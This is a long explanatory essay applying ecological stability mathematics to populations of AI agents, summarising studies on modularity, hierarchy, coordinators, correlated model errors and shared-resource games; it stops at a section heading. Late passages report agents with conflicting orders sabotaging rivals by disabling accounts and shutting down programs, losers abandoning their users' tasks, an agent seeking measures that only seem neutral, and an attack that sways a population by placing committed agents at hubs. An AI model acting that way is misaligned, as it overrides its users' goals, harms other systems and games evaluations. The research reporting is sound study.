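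In the worked example, 800 people and bots have four neighbours each, and c/b is about 0.29. Cooperation gains the advantage at about 5% tit-for-tat bots or 17% neutral ones. According to Fu and colleagues' formula, people cooperate about 42% of the time without bots. That rate peaks at about 78% with tit-for-tat bots and 56% with neutral ones, when bots make up 40% to 50% of the network, and falls as more bots are added.

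Even neutral bots help cooperation in small numbers because they separate some cooperators from defectors who would exploit them. They also leave each person with fewer human neighbours, which favours cooperation in this model. But cooperators do well by forming clusters, and too many bots break up those clusters and leave defectors with fewer cooperators nearby to copy. Tit-for-tat bots have the same drawback but help more because they directly make cooperation more rewarding than defection.

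The model measures stability by the chance that one person with a new strategy will eventually convert all the others. Cooperation lasts only if a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators. Local stability, by contrast, doesn't measure how often a rare series of chance events will move the population to another state.

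Fu and colleagues assume that payoffs only slightly affect whom people copy, and their formula becomes less accurate when bots outnumber people. They also ran small simulations with bots based on language models, and an intermediate number of bots again worked best. In the main example, they varied the share of bots in a network of 800 members with four neighbours each, so the peak reflects the balance between bots and people rather than population size.

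## Do modules and hierarchies restore stability?

Dividing a population into groups limits how far a disturbance can spread, but usually does little to stop it growing within a group. Hierarchies can be more stabilizing, and in some models they allow larger populations to be more stable. But agents in separate groups miss information held in other groups, and a population that relies on a coordinator may fail when the coordinator does.

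### May's suggestion of blocks

May suggested in 1972 that large communities would be more stable if species interacted mainly within blocks, now called modules. In his example, which came from Gardner and Ashby's simulations, a community of 12 species with 15% of its possible links was almost never stable. If the species instead formed three separate blocks of four, each with 45% of its possible links, the whole community was stable 35% of the time.

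May's criterion doesn't explain this difference, because SC is 1.8 both for the undivided community (12 × 0.15) and for each block (4 × 0.45). With the link strengths and self-regulation that Gardner and Ashby used, both should be unstable. But the criterion describes large systems, and a block of four species can be stable by chance. If three independent blocks are all stable 35% of the time, each one is stable about 70% of the time. Ten blocks would all be stable only 3% of the time, so the advantage of blocks shrinks as the community gains more of them. Species in blocks also have slightly fewer links, 1.35 on average rather than 1.65, which helps a little.

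### Groups contain a disturbance

If 100 agents have a connectance of 0.1, SC is 10. With d = 1, the fixed point is stable if σ is below 1/√10, or about 0.32. If the same agents are split into ten separate groups of ten, with every agent linked to all the others in its group, each group has S = 10 and C = 1. SC is still 10 for each group, so the limit on σ stays the same.

Splitting the population into separate groups limits how far a disturbance can travel. If the 100 agents have random two-way links, about two thirds of the population is within two links of any given agent. In the separate groups, a disturbance can reach at most nine other agents. But any of the ten groups could be unstable. If each has a 10% chance of being unstable, there is a 65% chance that at least one is.

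Removing links does raise the limit on σ. If the agents in each group keep only half their links, SC falls to 5 and the limit rises to 0.45. For the same reason, learning agents settled easily on a ring, where each had only two neighbours.

False claims behave similarly. The spectral radius is 9 for the fully linked groups of ten and about 11 for the random network. At the rates of persuasion and correction in the earlier example, errors grow if the radius exceeds 4. An error would therefore grow in both populations, but in the divided one it could mislead only ten agents. In groups of four it would die out, because each agent would read only three others and the radius would be 3.

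This protection lasts only while the groups stay separate. The agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart in July 2026 found one another through a shared software store.

Groups of species in nature are rarely separate. Ecologists measure modularity as the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the links were random. According to *Algorithmic reconstruction of trophic networks from open-access species lists*, measured food webs typically score between 0.2 and 0.4. The species that connect the groups can matter more than those with the most links, because losing them may break up the network and cause further extinctions.

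*Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability* reports strong agreement among studies of microbes that more modular communities are more stable. The evidence is limited, though, because most of the studies concern soil and some use modularity itself as a measure of stability.

### When modules change the threshold

In *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016) tested May's suggestion by rearranging links without changing their number or strength. They simulated communities of 1,000 species with 20% of the possible links, divided the species into two groups, and varied the share of links inside the groups. They compared the self-regulation each community needed to be stable with the amount it needed when its links were placed at random.

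| Average effect between species | Links mostly inside two equal groups | Links mostly inside two unequal groups | Links mostly between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Moderately stabilising | Less stabilising, or destabilising | Strongly destabilising |
| Zero | No effect | Destabilising | No effect for equal groups; can stabilise unequal ones if paired effects are opposed |
| Helpful | No effect | Destabilising | No effect for equal groups; destabilising for unequal ones |

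Dividing a population into equal groups doesn't change its stability when the average effect is zero, because each species keeps the same number of neighbours, as in the example of 100 agents. Unequal groups reduce stability because members of the larger group gain neighbours. If 100 agents have 10 neighbours on average and split into separate groups of 75 and 25 with the same connectance, those in the larger group have 12 neighbours and those in the smaller one have 4. The population is stable only if both groups are, and the larger group becomes unstable at a smaller σ than the undivided population would.

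When species mostly harm one another, modules improve stability modestly. Random links give some species many more rivals than others, which adds to the variation in the matrix, and concentrating the links inside groups makes their pattern more regular. If the sizes of the two effects in each pair are unrelated, the theory implies that splitting Grilli and colleagues' communities into two separate equal groups reduces the self-regulation they need for stability by about 9%. When the researchers added a food-web structure in which larger species eat smaller ones, the benefit almost disappeared.

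The worst arrangement in the table is two groups that harm each other but not their own members. The groups then behave like a single pair of competitors, and a rise in one reinforces itself by suppressing the other. Two companies could form this feedback loop if each company's agents competed only with the other's.

Grilli and colleagues also took a real network of contacts in a high school and assigned different strengths to its links. The network's structure made the system easier to stabilise when the links' average effect was negative and harder when it was positive. They conclude that researchers can't tell from a map of who interacts with whom whether a structure is stabilising unless they also estimate the strengths. The same applies to a diagram of which AI agents exchange messages. But Grilli and colleagues studied only local stability, and other researchers have found that modules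 help more species persist.

### Joining parts that are already stable

The social scientist Herbert Simon argued that complex systems develop more reliably if they form in levels, from simple parts that are stable on their own. In *Large-Scale Systems*, Siljak turned this idea into a theorem about systems whose parts may lose contact and reconnect.

Take two teams of agents that recover from disturbances at rates r₁ and r₂ when left alone. Let a and b be upper limits on how strongly each team can disturb the other. The combined system is stable if

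r₁·r₂ > a·b.

If both teams recover at rate 1 and the limits on the links between them are 0.5 and 1.5, the system is stable because the product of the limits, 0.75, is less than 1. It remains stable if the links fail, come back or vary in strength up to those limits. Systems with more teams need a similar set of conditions. Like Gershgorin's theorem, this guarantee covers the worst case, so it allows only weak links between teams.

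The requirement that each part be stable alone rules out a worker that depends on a supervisor. Write x₁ for the worker's error and x₂ for the strength of the supervisor's correction:

rate of change of x₁ = 0.5·x₁ − x₂

rate of change of x₂ = x₁ − x₂

The eigenvalues are about −0.25 ± 0.66i, so errors fade while the supervisor is working. If the supervisor stops, only the term 0.5·x₁ remains and the error doubles about every 1.4 units of time. Someone who tested only the complete system would not notice this weakness.

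### Neat feeding levels

Food webs have levels too. In *Trophic coherence determines food-web stability*, Johnson, Domínguez-García and colleagues (2014) found that how neatly species fall into these levels predicts a food web's stability better than its size or number of links does.

A species' trophic level is 1 plus the average level of whatever it eats. Plants have level 1, rabbits have level 2, and a fox that eats only rabbits has level 3. An animal that eats both plants and rabbits equally has level 2.5, so its link to plants spans 1.5 levels and its link to rabbits spans 0.5. Across a whole food web, links always span one level on average. Johnson and colleagues call a food web coherent if its links are close to that average. They measure incoherence by the standard deviation of the spans, q, which is 0 when every link spans exactly one level.

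They calculated how much self-regulation 46 real food webs would need to be stable. The square root of the number of species explained 6% of the variation in this amount, the square root of the number of links per species explained 46%, and q explained 60%. When they left out cannibalism, which acts as self-regulation, q explained 80%. Jacquet and colleagues had found no connection between the number of links and stability, but both studies concluded that real food webs have some stabilising structure that random ones lack.

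Johnson and colleagues also proved that a perfectly coherent web with equal link strengths is stable at any size if it has even a trace of self-regulation. The weights in Thorne's method show why. If a predator gains 0.2 units for every unit its prey loses, the two effects cancel in the weighted sum when the predator's deviation counts five times as much as the prey's. In a perfectly coherent web, this works for every link if each level counts five times as much as the one below. No weight works for the animal that eats both plants and rabbits, because it would have to count five times as much as each, and a rabbit already counts five times as much as a plant.

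To see how stability changes with size, they built artificial food webs by adding species one at a time. Each newcomer picked its first prey at random, then favoured other prey at similar levels in the food chain. In their main test, links per species grew in proportion to √S, where S is the number of species. When newcomers chose their other prey almost regardless of level, the self-regulation a web needed to be stable grew roughly as the fourth root of S, as May's theory predicts, so a web 16 times as large needed about twice as much. When newcomers chose prey at nearly the same level, larger webs needed less self-regulation.

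These calculations rely on the structure of each web and assume that every predator is equally efficient, although the results were similar when efficiencies varied. The benefit of size can also disappear or reverse if the upper levels of a web contain more living matter than the lower ones. Allesina and Tang had found that adding a realistic food-web structure makes predator-prey communities less stable. The findings probably disagree because the standard models of food-web structure, according to Johnson and colleagues, produce webs that are less coherent than real ones.

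Johnson and colleagues expect coherence to matter in other networks, including those that carry information. A layered group of AI agents would gain the same protection only if the levels affected each other in opposite directions, for example if workers' errors led reviewers to object and the objections reduced the errors. Even then, if the agents acted in turns, strong corrections could make errors swing more widely, as the prices of the follower and the undercutter did.

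### Hierarchies that lose their lower ranks

In *Generalised Lotka-Volterra model with hierarchical interactions*, Poley, Baron and Galla (2022) studied a different kind of hierarchy, in which species gain more on average from those below them than from those above. Their model lets populations grow, shrink and die out before the community settles.

A strong hierarchy made communities more stable, but fewer species survived and abundances were lower. These results are connected. If effects vary equally in both directions, a community is stable against small pushes when

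(1 + Γ)·σ√φ < 1,

where φ is the share of species that survive, Γ is the correlation between the two effects in each pair, and σ is the standard deviation of the effects multiplied by the square root of the original number of species. This is May's criterion applied to the survivors. The strength of the hierarchy doesn't appear in it, so hierarchy improves this kind of stability only by removing species. With σ = 1.5 and no correlation, the community is stable only if fewer than 44% of the species survive. The losses fall mainly on the lower ranks.

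Hierarchy makes communities less stable if it also makes species' effects on each other more variable in one direction than in the other. For example, if the standard deviation is 3σ for effects on higher-ranked species and σ/3 for effects on lower-ranked ones, the limit on survivors falls from 44% to 22%.

A hierarchy can also prevent the runaway growth that mutualism may cause. In simulated communities where species helped one another on average, populations grew without limit when all ranks benefited equally. They settled when the average help going to higher ranks was more than about 1.4 and the help going to lower ranks was less than about 0.6, relative to an overall average of 1. Help that passes up the ranking and back down is then weaker, because 1.4 × 0.6 is 0.84, compared with 1 when all ranks benefit equally.

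### Well-connected agents can overturn a convention

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, October 2026) is a large study of network shape among language-model agents playing the word-matching naming game. It simulated up to 100,000 agents by reusing the response probabilities that Flint and colleagues had earlier recorded from four models. In some networks every agent could meet every other, and in others each had exactly four contacts. In a third kind, most agents had fewer than ten contacts, but a few had up to 100.

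The researchers tested how firmly a population of 10,000 agents held an established word by replacing some of them with committed agents that always used the other word. The table shows the median share of committed agents at which the population switched in half the runs.

| Position of the committed agents | Very uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
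| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

In the uneven network, about 260 committed agents in the best positions had the same effect as 1,600 in random positions. This tests how well the network resists a permanent push, so eigenvalues at full agreement would not predict the result. An attacker would only need to place committed agents where many others would meet them, without hacking any agents or disguising any messages.

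Having few contacts did not reliably protect a population either. When committed agents were placed at random, they had to make up 29% of the population to replace the word that Phi agents preferred if everyone could meet, but 13% if each agent had four contacts. For Llama agents, the required share rose from 24% to 31%.

Sparse networks did help large Llama populations agree on "old" or "young". These populations always agreed when each agent had four fixed contacts, even with 100,000 agents, but never when everyone could meet. They also never agreed if the simulation reshuffled the contacts before every meeting, so fixed contacts apparently let small areas of agreement form and spread. Large populations on the same networks did not agree on "less" or "more".

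Sparseness also slowed agreement, by up to 12 times for one pair of words, and in two cases changed which word the agents settled on. GPT-4o agents nearly always chose "she" over "he" when everyone could meet, but populations of 100,000 agents with four contacts each always chose "he". Passaro and colleagues varied only how many contacts agents had and otherwise linked them at random, so their results apply to hubs and sparse links, not modules.

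### What a coordinator can filter out

A hub can also catch errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models workers that each complete a separate part of a task. If the workers make errors independently and any error spoils the result, the chance of failure grows with the number of workers in the same way as the chance of a first cheat. With n workers, it is at most n times the failure rate of one agent. If each worker makes an error 5% of the time, a team of four fails 18.5% of the time. A coordinator that catches three quarters of the errors lowers this to 4.9%, about the same as a single agent. Larger teams need a more reliable coordinator. With 100 workers, it would have to catch 99% of the errors to keep the failure rate at 5%. The model does not include errors that the coordinator adds.

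Google researchers Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested such arrangements in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They first tested 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and later expanded the study to 260. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the other teams, the agents debated as peers, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

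| Arrangement | "Error amplification" | Success in financial analysis | Success in planning | Success in fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 17.2 | +57% | −70% | −15% |
| Peers | 7.8 | +75% | −42% | −5% |
| Coordinator and peers | 5.1 | +73% | −39% | −2% |
| Coordinator | 4.4 | +81% | −50% | −3% |

The percentages compare each team's success rate with that of a single agent.

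The amplification figures are easy to misread. The revised paper defines them as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from records of what the agents did. Google's announcement of the study, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), described them as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Single agents failed 53% of the time on average, so no team's average failure rate could be twice as high, and the teams' actual rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high. *Biological Motifs* quotes the figures 17.2 and 4.4 next to its theorem, but the Google teams had at most four agents, so the theorem's limit for them would be about 4.

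Teams with a coordinator still did better than teams of independent agents with no checking on five of the study's six benchmarks. The exception was a test of work in a computer terminal, where the coordinator reduced success by 19% and independent agents slightly improved it. Part of the coordinator's advantage may come from comparing answers at all, since even a simple vote among the independent agents might have caught some of their mistakes.

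Teams with a coordinator also had more overhead, equal to 285% of a single agent's work, compared with 58% for teams of independent agents. In the planning task, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft an item in three steps. The coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job was necessary. Financial analysis was easier to divide because different agents could read regulatory news and company filings at the same time.

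A coordinator can only catch errors that it has some way to recognise. In a test from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), one agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent was not told that any scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so lies eventually contradicted honest reports. As lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. If every scout had covered a separate area, no model could have found the liar this way, so dividing work without overlap removes a useful check.

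A hub that accepts an error can spread it quickly, as happened with the codeword in the star network that Xie and colleagues tested. Parks and Alharthi's star network accumulated the smallest errors but was the most sensitive to an outside disturbance. A coordinator at the hub can therefore remove ordinary mistakes, but it can also spread its own.

### Agents working as peers

Anthropic also tested agents with no clear hierarchy. In one experiment, 45 agents shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 software projects. The Mythos Preview swarm found 266 flaws and produced 27 million tokens (units of text). Agents that each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating found 21 flaws and produced 6.5 million tokens. About half of the swarm's discoveries were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two methods were about equally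 efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods.

The agents looking for flaws did not depend on one another's work. Coordination was harder when teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. As teams of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents grew, a smaller share of their proposed changes entered the shared code, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided these conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Each agent was in effect its own module and barely worked with the others. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted, so close collaboration does not inevitably lead to conflict.

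Naming one agent as chief executive and telling the others to follow its assignments made little difference, and the games were poor in every version. This is weak evidence against hierarchy because the chief executive had no special control over which changes entered the code.

Dividing information among agents can lead them to a wrong decision even when they are free to talk. Anthropic gave all four agents in a group the same facts favouring the wrong choice, and divided the facts favouring the right choice among them so that each agent knew some that the others did not. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of most models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, although groups of Mythos 5 agents reached about 85%. The agents either did not mention their private facts or did not press them once the others seemed to agree.

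The clearest case for some kind of authority came from three agents with incompatible orders. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model, the agents began to sabotage their rivals, for example by disabling their accounts or repeatedly shutting down their programs. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, sometimes after one had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. One agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust.

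## Does variety among the agents make the whole steadier?

Variety can make a population's combined output steadier even while its individual members become less steady. This benefit depends on how much members fail at different times or in different ways, and different language models often make the same mistakes. When agents compete for a scarce resource, variety can make them overload it more often.

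### How May and Elton could both be right

Ecologists partly reconciled May with Elton by considering the stability of a community as a whole separately from the stability of its individual species. *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Functioning* (Tilman, Isbell and Cowles, 2014) notes that May suggested this himself in the 1974 second printing of his book, where he added that the whole could be steadier at higher diversity even if its populations were less steady. Ecologists mostly overlooked the idea for two decades.

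The Lotka–Volterra equations show how this can happen. Suppose that S species compete equally, each grows at rate 1 when rare, and a rival slows a species' growth b times as much as an equal amount of its own kind does. Near the fixed point, a rise shared by all the species fades at rate 1, however many there are. A change in which one species gains what another loses fades at the rate

(1 − b)/(1 − b + S·b).

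With b = 0.5, this rate is 1/3 for two species and 1/11 for ten. The eigenvalue test depends on the slowest-fading pattern, so the larger community counts as less stable. But its total recovers just as fast as the smaller community's. One species can stay unusually common for a long time while a rival stays unusually rare, and the total barely changes.

Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, tested the idea in 168 plots in a Minnesota field. They sowed each plot with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species, chosen at random from a pool of 18, and weighed samples of the plants every August for ten years. Growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold over that time. They measured a plot's stability as its average plant weight over the years divided by the standard deviation of that weight. Plots with 16 species were about 70% more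 stable than plots with one, but individual species were less stable in plots with more species.

One cause was averaging. A species' variance rose in proportion to its average weight raised to the power 1.6. If 16 equally common species replace one, with the same total average weight, and fluctuate independently, each fluctuates about 74% more relative to its own average weight than the original species did, but their total fluctuates 56% less. The measured gain in stability was smaller, probably because real species are not equally common and do not fluctuate independently.

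The other cause was that plots with 16 species grew 180% more plant matter than plots with one, so fluctuations were smaller relative to the total. Tilman and colleagues considered this the larger cause in their 2014 review. In other species-rich grasslands, averaging generally contributed most (*Climate variability reduces biomass stability in species-rich grasslands, depending on management*). The benefit of variety may also take years to appear. It was stronger in the second half of the Minnesota experiment, and Wagg, Roscher and colleagues (2022) report a similar trend elsewhere in *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment*.

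Diversity's effect on single species is less consistent. *Linking biodiversity and ecosystems* notes that greater diversity has made individual populations less stable in some studies and more stable in others, including some on aquatic food webs.

### Variety as insurance

In 1999 Yachi and Loreau described biodiversity as a form of insurance. If one grass suffers in dry years and another in wet years, a meadow with both has one that grows well in either. In their model, the productivity of communities with more species varied less over time and was higher on average.

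This works only if the species respond differently to the weather. *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability* (Loreau and de Mazancourt, 2013) shows that competition alone is not enough, using a model in which species differ only in how they respond to their environment. Stronger competition often makes populations rise and fall at different times, which would steady the total, but it also makes each population fluctuate more, and the two effects cancel exactly. Competition can even make the total less steady, because it reduces the total and so makes chance births and deaths matter more.

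A population of AI agents would gain the same insurance if, for example, a misleading type of document fooled some of them but not others. Running more agents that all fall for it would not help.

### How much a larger group averages out

Suppose that each member's output has variance v and that any two members' outputs have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n members is n·v from the members themselves plus n(n − 1)·r·v from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

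v[r + (1 − r)/n].

| Number of members | Variance at r = 0 | Variance at r = 0.2 | Variance at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | v | v |
| 10 | 0.1v | 0.28v | 0.64v |
| 100 | 0.01v | 0.208v | 0.604v |
| 1,000 | 0.001v | 0.201v | 0.600v |

As in the earlier model of agents that average their answers, correlation limits how far extra members can reduce the variance. At r = 0.6, the variance never falls below 0.6v, however many members there are. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so running more of them adds little insurance.

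A mixture of models can have a steadier average than a larger number of copies of one model. Suppose that copies of the same model have a correlation of 0.6, while agents on different models have a correlation of 0.4. If 100 agents are divided equally among five models, the variance of their average is 0.444v, where v is the variance of a single agent. With copies of only one model, the variance stays above 0.6v, even with a million agents.

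### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Different models fail on the same questions far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same developer made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

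*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports even closer agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote was wrong even though some model had answered correctly.

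Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the averaging formula to such votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best judge 71.8%, whereas a majority of equally accurate independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. The correct answers came from votes among 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions, though Kohli estimated that difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

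The correlation was much higher when Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast events. Their errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical of human forecasters. However, Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Sensible forecasters are surprised by the same unlikely events, so even forecasts that gave every event its true probability would have strongly correlated errors by this measure. The 0.77 therefore overstates how far the models share mistakes that better forecasters could avoid.

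Choosing models from different families helps only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) applied simple classifiers to the internal activity of 15 models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another type of classifier, those shares were 8.4% and 8.9%.

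The reason is that two models also accept the same false claim by coincidence. If each wrongly accepts a share p of false claims, both accept the same one with probability

p² + r·p(1 − p).

With p = 20%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this probability from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but lowering p to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate model can therefore be a better choice than a more unusual one.

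Average correlations are also a poor guide to how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, although a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. No vote or other way of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of them. Even so, an operator who knows only the average correlation could badly underestimate the risk that all the agents fail together.

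In all these tests, the models answered separately. Agents that read one another's work may make even more similar errors.

### When varied agents compete for a resource

Averaging helps when someone combines the agents' outputs. If the agents draw on a shared resource instead, the outcome depends on whether their total demand exceeds its capacity. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Neil Johnson, 2026) studies this case with seven agents and a resource that can serve C of them at a time.

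The agents ran on six small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. In each round, a model read a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next one. A program used this prediction to calculate the chance that demand would stay within capacity. "Followers" tended to request the resource when that chance was high, while "opposers" tended to request it when the chance was low. Agents that requested the resource scored a point if demand stayed within capacity and lost one if it did not. The scoring was reversed for agents that held back.

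Johnson compared five kinds of population by how often they overloaded the resource. N is the number of agents.

| Population | Overload when C/N is below about 0.5 | Overload when C/N is above about 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents that decide by independent coin flips | Lowest | Higher than for varied learners |
| Identical agents that learn | Highest | Higher than for varied learners |
| Different models, all followers, without learning | In between | In between |
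| Different models that learn ("varied learners") | High | Near zero |
| Varied learners that also form groups | High, but lower than without groups | Near zero, but generally higher than without groups |

The results switched near C/N = 0.5 in populations of 7, 11 and 15 agents. The varied learners started with dispositions spread evenly from complete follower to complete opposer. When capacity is scarce, the models usually predict an overload, so the followers hold back and three or four opposers make requests, which is too many for one or two places. When capacity is plentiful, the followers make requests and the opposers hold back, and the three or four requests fit into five places. Demand stays near half the population in both cases, so overload depends on whether half the population fits within capacity.

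Among agents that learned, variety reduced overload when capacity was scarce, because identical learners could all make requests at once. The result for the coin flippers does not mean that identical agents are generally safer. The coin flippers used no language model, and Johnson set their chance of making a request to exactly C/N, which the other agents did not know.

The near-zero overload at high capacity also meant that some places went unused. With five places, the varied learners that formed groups kept demand around three or four. Coin flippers would use all five on average, but would cause an overload in 36% of rounds. Johnson's comparison counts only overloads, so it does not account for the unused places.

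### How groups limited the swings

In the last kind of population, a program let agents join others with similar dispositions and leave groups that did badly. Within about 50 rounds, they typically split into a group of three followers, a group of three opposers and one agent on its own.

Johnson attributes the effect to the size of the blocs that move together. If all the members of a bloc act alike, the bloc adds variance to demand in proportion to the square of its size. One bloc of seven adds 7² = 49 units, while separate blocs of three, three and one add 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. Splitting the large bloc therefore prevents the largest surges. With 15 agents, forming groups reduced the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.4 but raised it by 8.9 points at C/N = 0.67.

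The explanation for the reversal is less convincing. Johnson treats ungrouped agents as a possible herd when capacity is scarce, but describes them as less correlated than the grouped agents when it is plentiful. He also built the grouping into the software, so the experiment does not show that agents would form groups on their own.

Adding agents without adding capacity lowers C/N. Seven electric cars sharing five charging points have a ratio of 0.71, and 15 cars sharing the same five have a ratio of 0.33. If Johnson's result applied to them, the same mixture of models that prevented overload with seven cars would often cause it with 15.

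### Why larger models asked for too much

Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with commercial models in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. They told the agents the number of players and the capacity, and gave many of them a personality, such as optimistic or cautious. With four agents and two places, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8%. Four agents that each flipped a fair coin would do so in 31.25%.

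Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning makes the agents act together. If each agent makes a request with probability p and any two agents' choices have correlation r, the variance of total demand is

N·p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)r].

This is the averaging formula multiplied by N², because it describes a total instead of an average. Any positive correlation makes demand vary more around its mean.

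But correlation can't be the whole explanation. With two places, every overload involves at least three requests, so overloads in 72.5% of rounds mean the larger models averaged at least 2.2 requests per round, more than the places available.

This is even clearer when three agents with the same personality share one place. Optimists overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds and cautious agents in 25%, yet the agents' choices within each group were almost uncorrelated. Three independent agents that each request the resource 80% of the time would overload it in 90% of rounds. Making agents less alike reduces swings in demand, but it doesn't correct a shared tendency to ask too often.

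The comparison between larger and smaller models is also weak evidence about intelligence. The 43 runs differed in personalities, capacity and randomness as well as model size, and none had more than four agents.

The variance formula can be applied to larger populations if capacity is assumed to grow with them. Suppose 1,000 agents share 500 places and each makes a request with probability 0.475. If they decide independently, demand averages 475 with a standard deviation of about 16, and it exceeds capacity in only about 5% of rounds. A correlation of 0.1 between their decisions raises the standard deviation to about 159. Small correlations therefore matter much more in a large population, where they can cancel most of the benefit of size. Even if all the agents run on the same model, they can avoid these correlations by each making the final decision at random.

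### Which quantity variety steadies

Variety mainly steadies totals and averages. A company that pools 100 agents' sales forecasts benefits when their errors cancel out, but a customer who relies on one of those agents still gets that agent's errors. The customer benefits from variety only if another agent can take over when the first one fails, as one grass can replace another in a dry year.

The benefit also depends on how much each member's variance, v, rises as the population grows. The averaging formula treats v as fixed, but interactions can make each member fluctuate more. For n uncorrelated members, the variance of the average is v/n. If growing from 10 to 100 agents raises v fivefold, the variance of the average halves, but if v rises twentyfold, it doubles. Variety can therefore make a larger population steadier overall even as its members become less steady, provided that v grows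 more slowly than the number of agents and their fluctuations remain largely independent.

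## How far does the comparison with ecosystems hold?

The mathematics of ecological stability applies fairly well to AI agents when small disturbances spread through links that change little. But operators can launch copies of an agent in bulk, agents can change which other agents they take input from, and few agent populations have existed long enough to lose their unstable combinations. More of these differences increase instability than reduce it.

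### The case for the comparison

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that studying the equilibria of a group of agents is not enough, because agents that adapt to one another may never reach one. They describe feedback loops, endless cycles, chaos and sudden shifts as separate dangers. In the 2010 flash crash, for example, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies found that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

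They expect AI to make networks larger, because operators can easily copy software, and also denser and faster. Larger networks have more agents (S), and denser ones have a higher connectance (C). Speed matters if interactions between agents become faster but corrections do not. Suppose people supply all the correction in a population, and its agents begin to influence one another ten times as fast. The interaction strength σ rises tenfold but the self-regulation d stays the same, so May's limit on the number of agents, d²/(σ²C), falls to a hundredth of what it was.

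In *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, to revise rules as evidence arrives, and to set risk thresholds that allow action on incomplete evidence. They argue that a spreading failure, like a pandemic, becomes harder to stop as it grows. For example, a fault that affects 10 agents and doubles every day would affect 1,280 after a week.

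This argument depends on the fault spreading by itself. Below the stability threshold, the fault fades, and waiting for better evidence does much less harm. Regulators would therefore need a way to tell which side of the threshold a population is on. Ecological models may help. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems.

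The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests game theory for problems involving a few agents whose dealings carry high stakes. It considers complex systems theory, which includes May's work, a better fit for risks that arise from very many interactions that may each matter little.

### What happened when finance borrowed the idea

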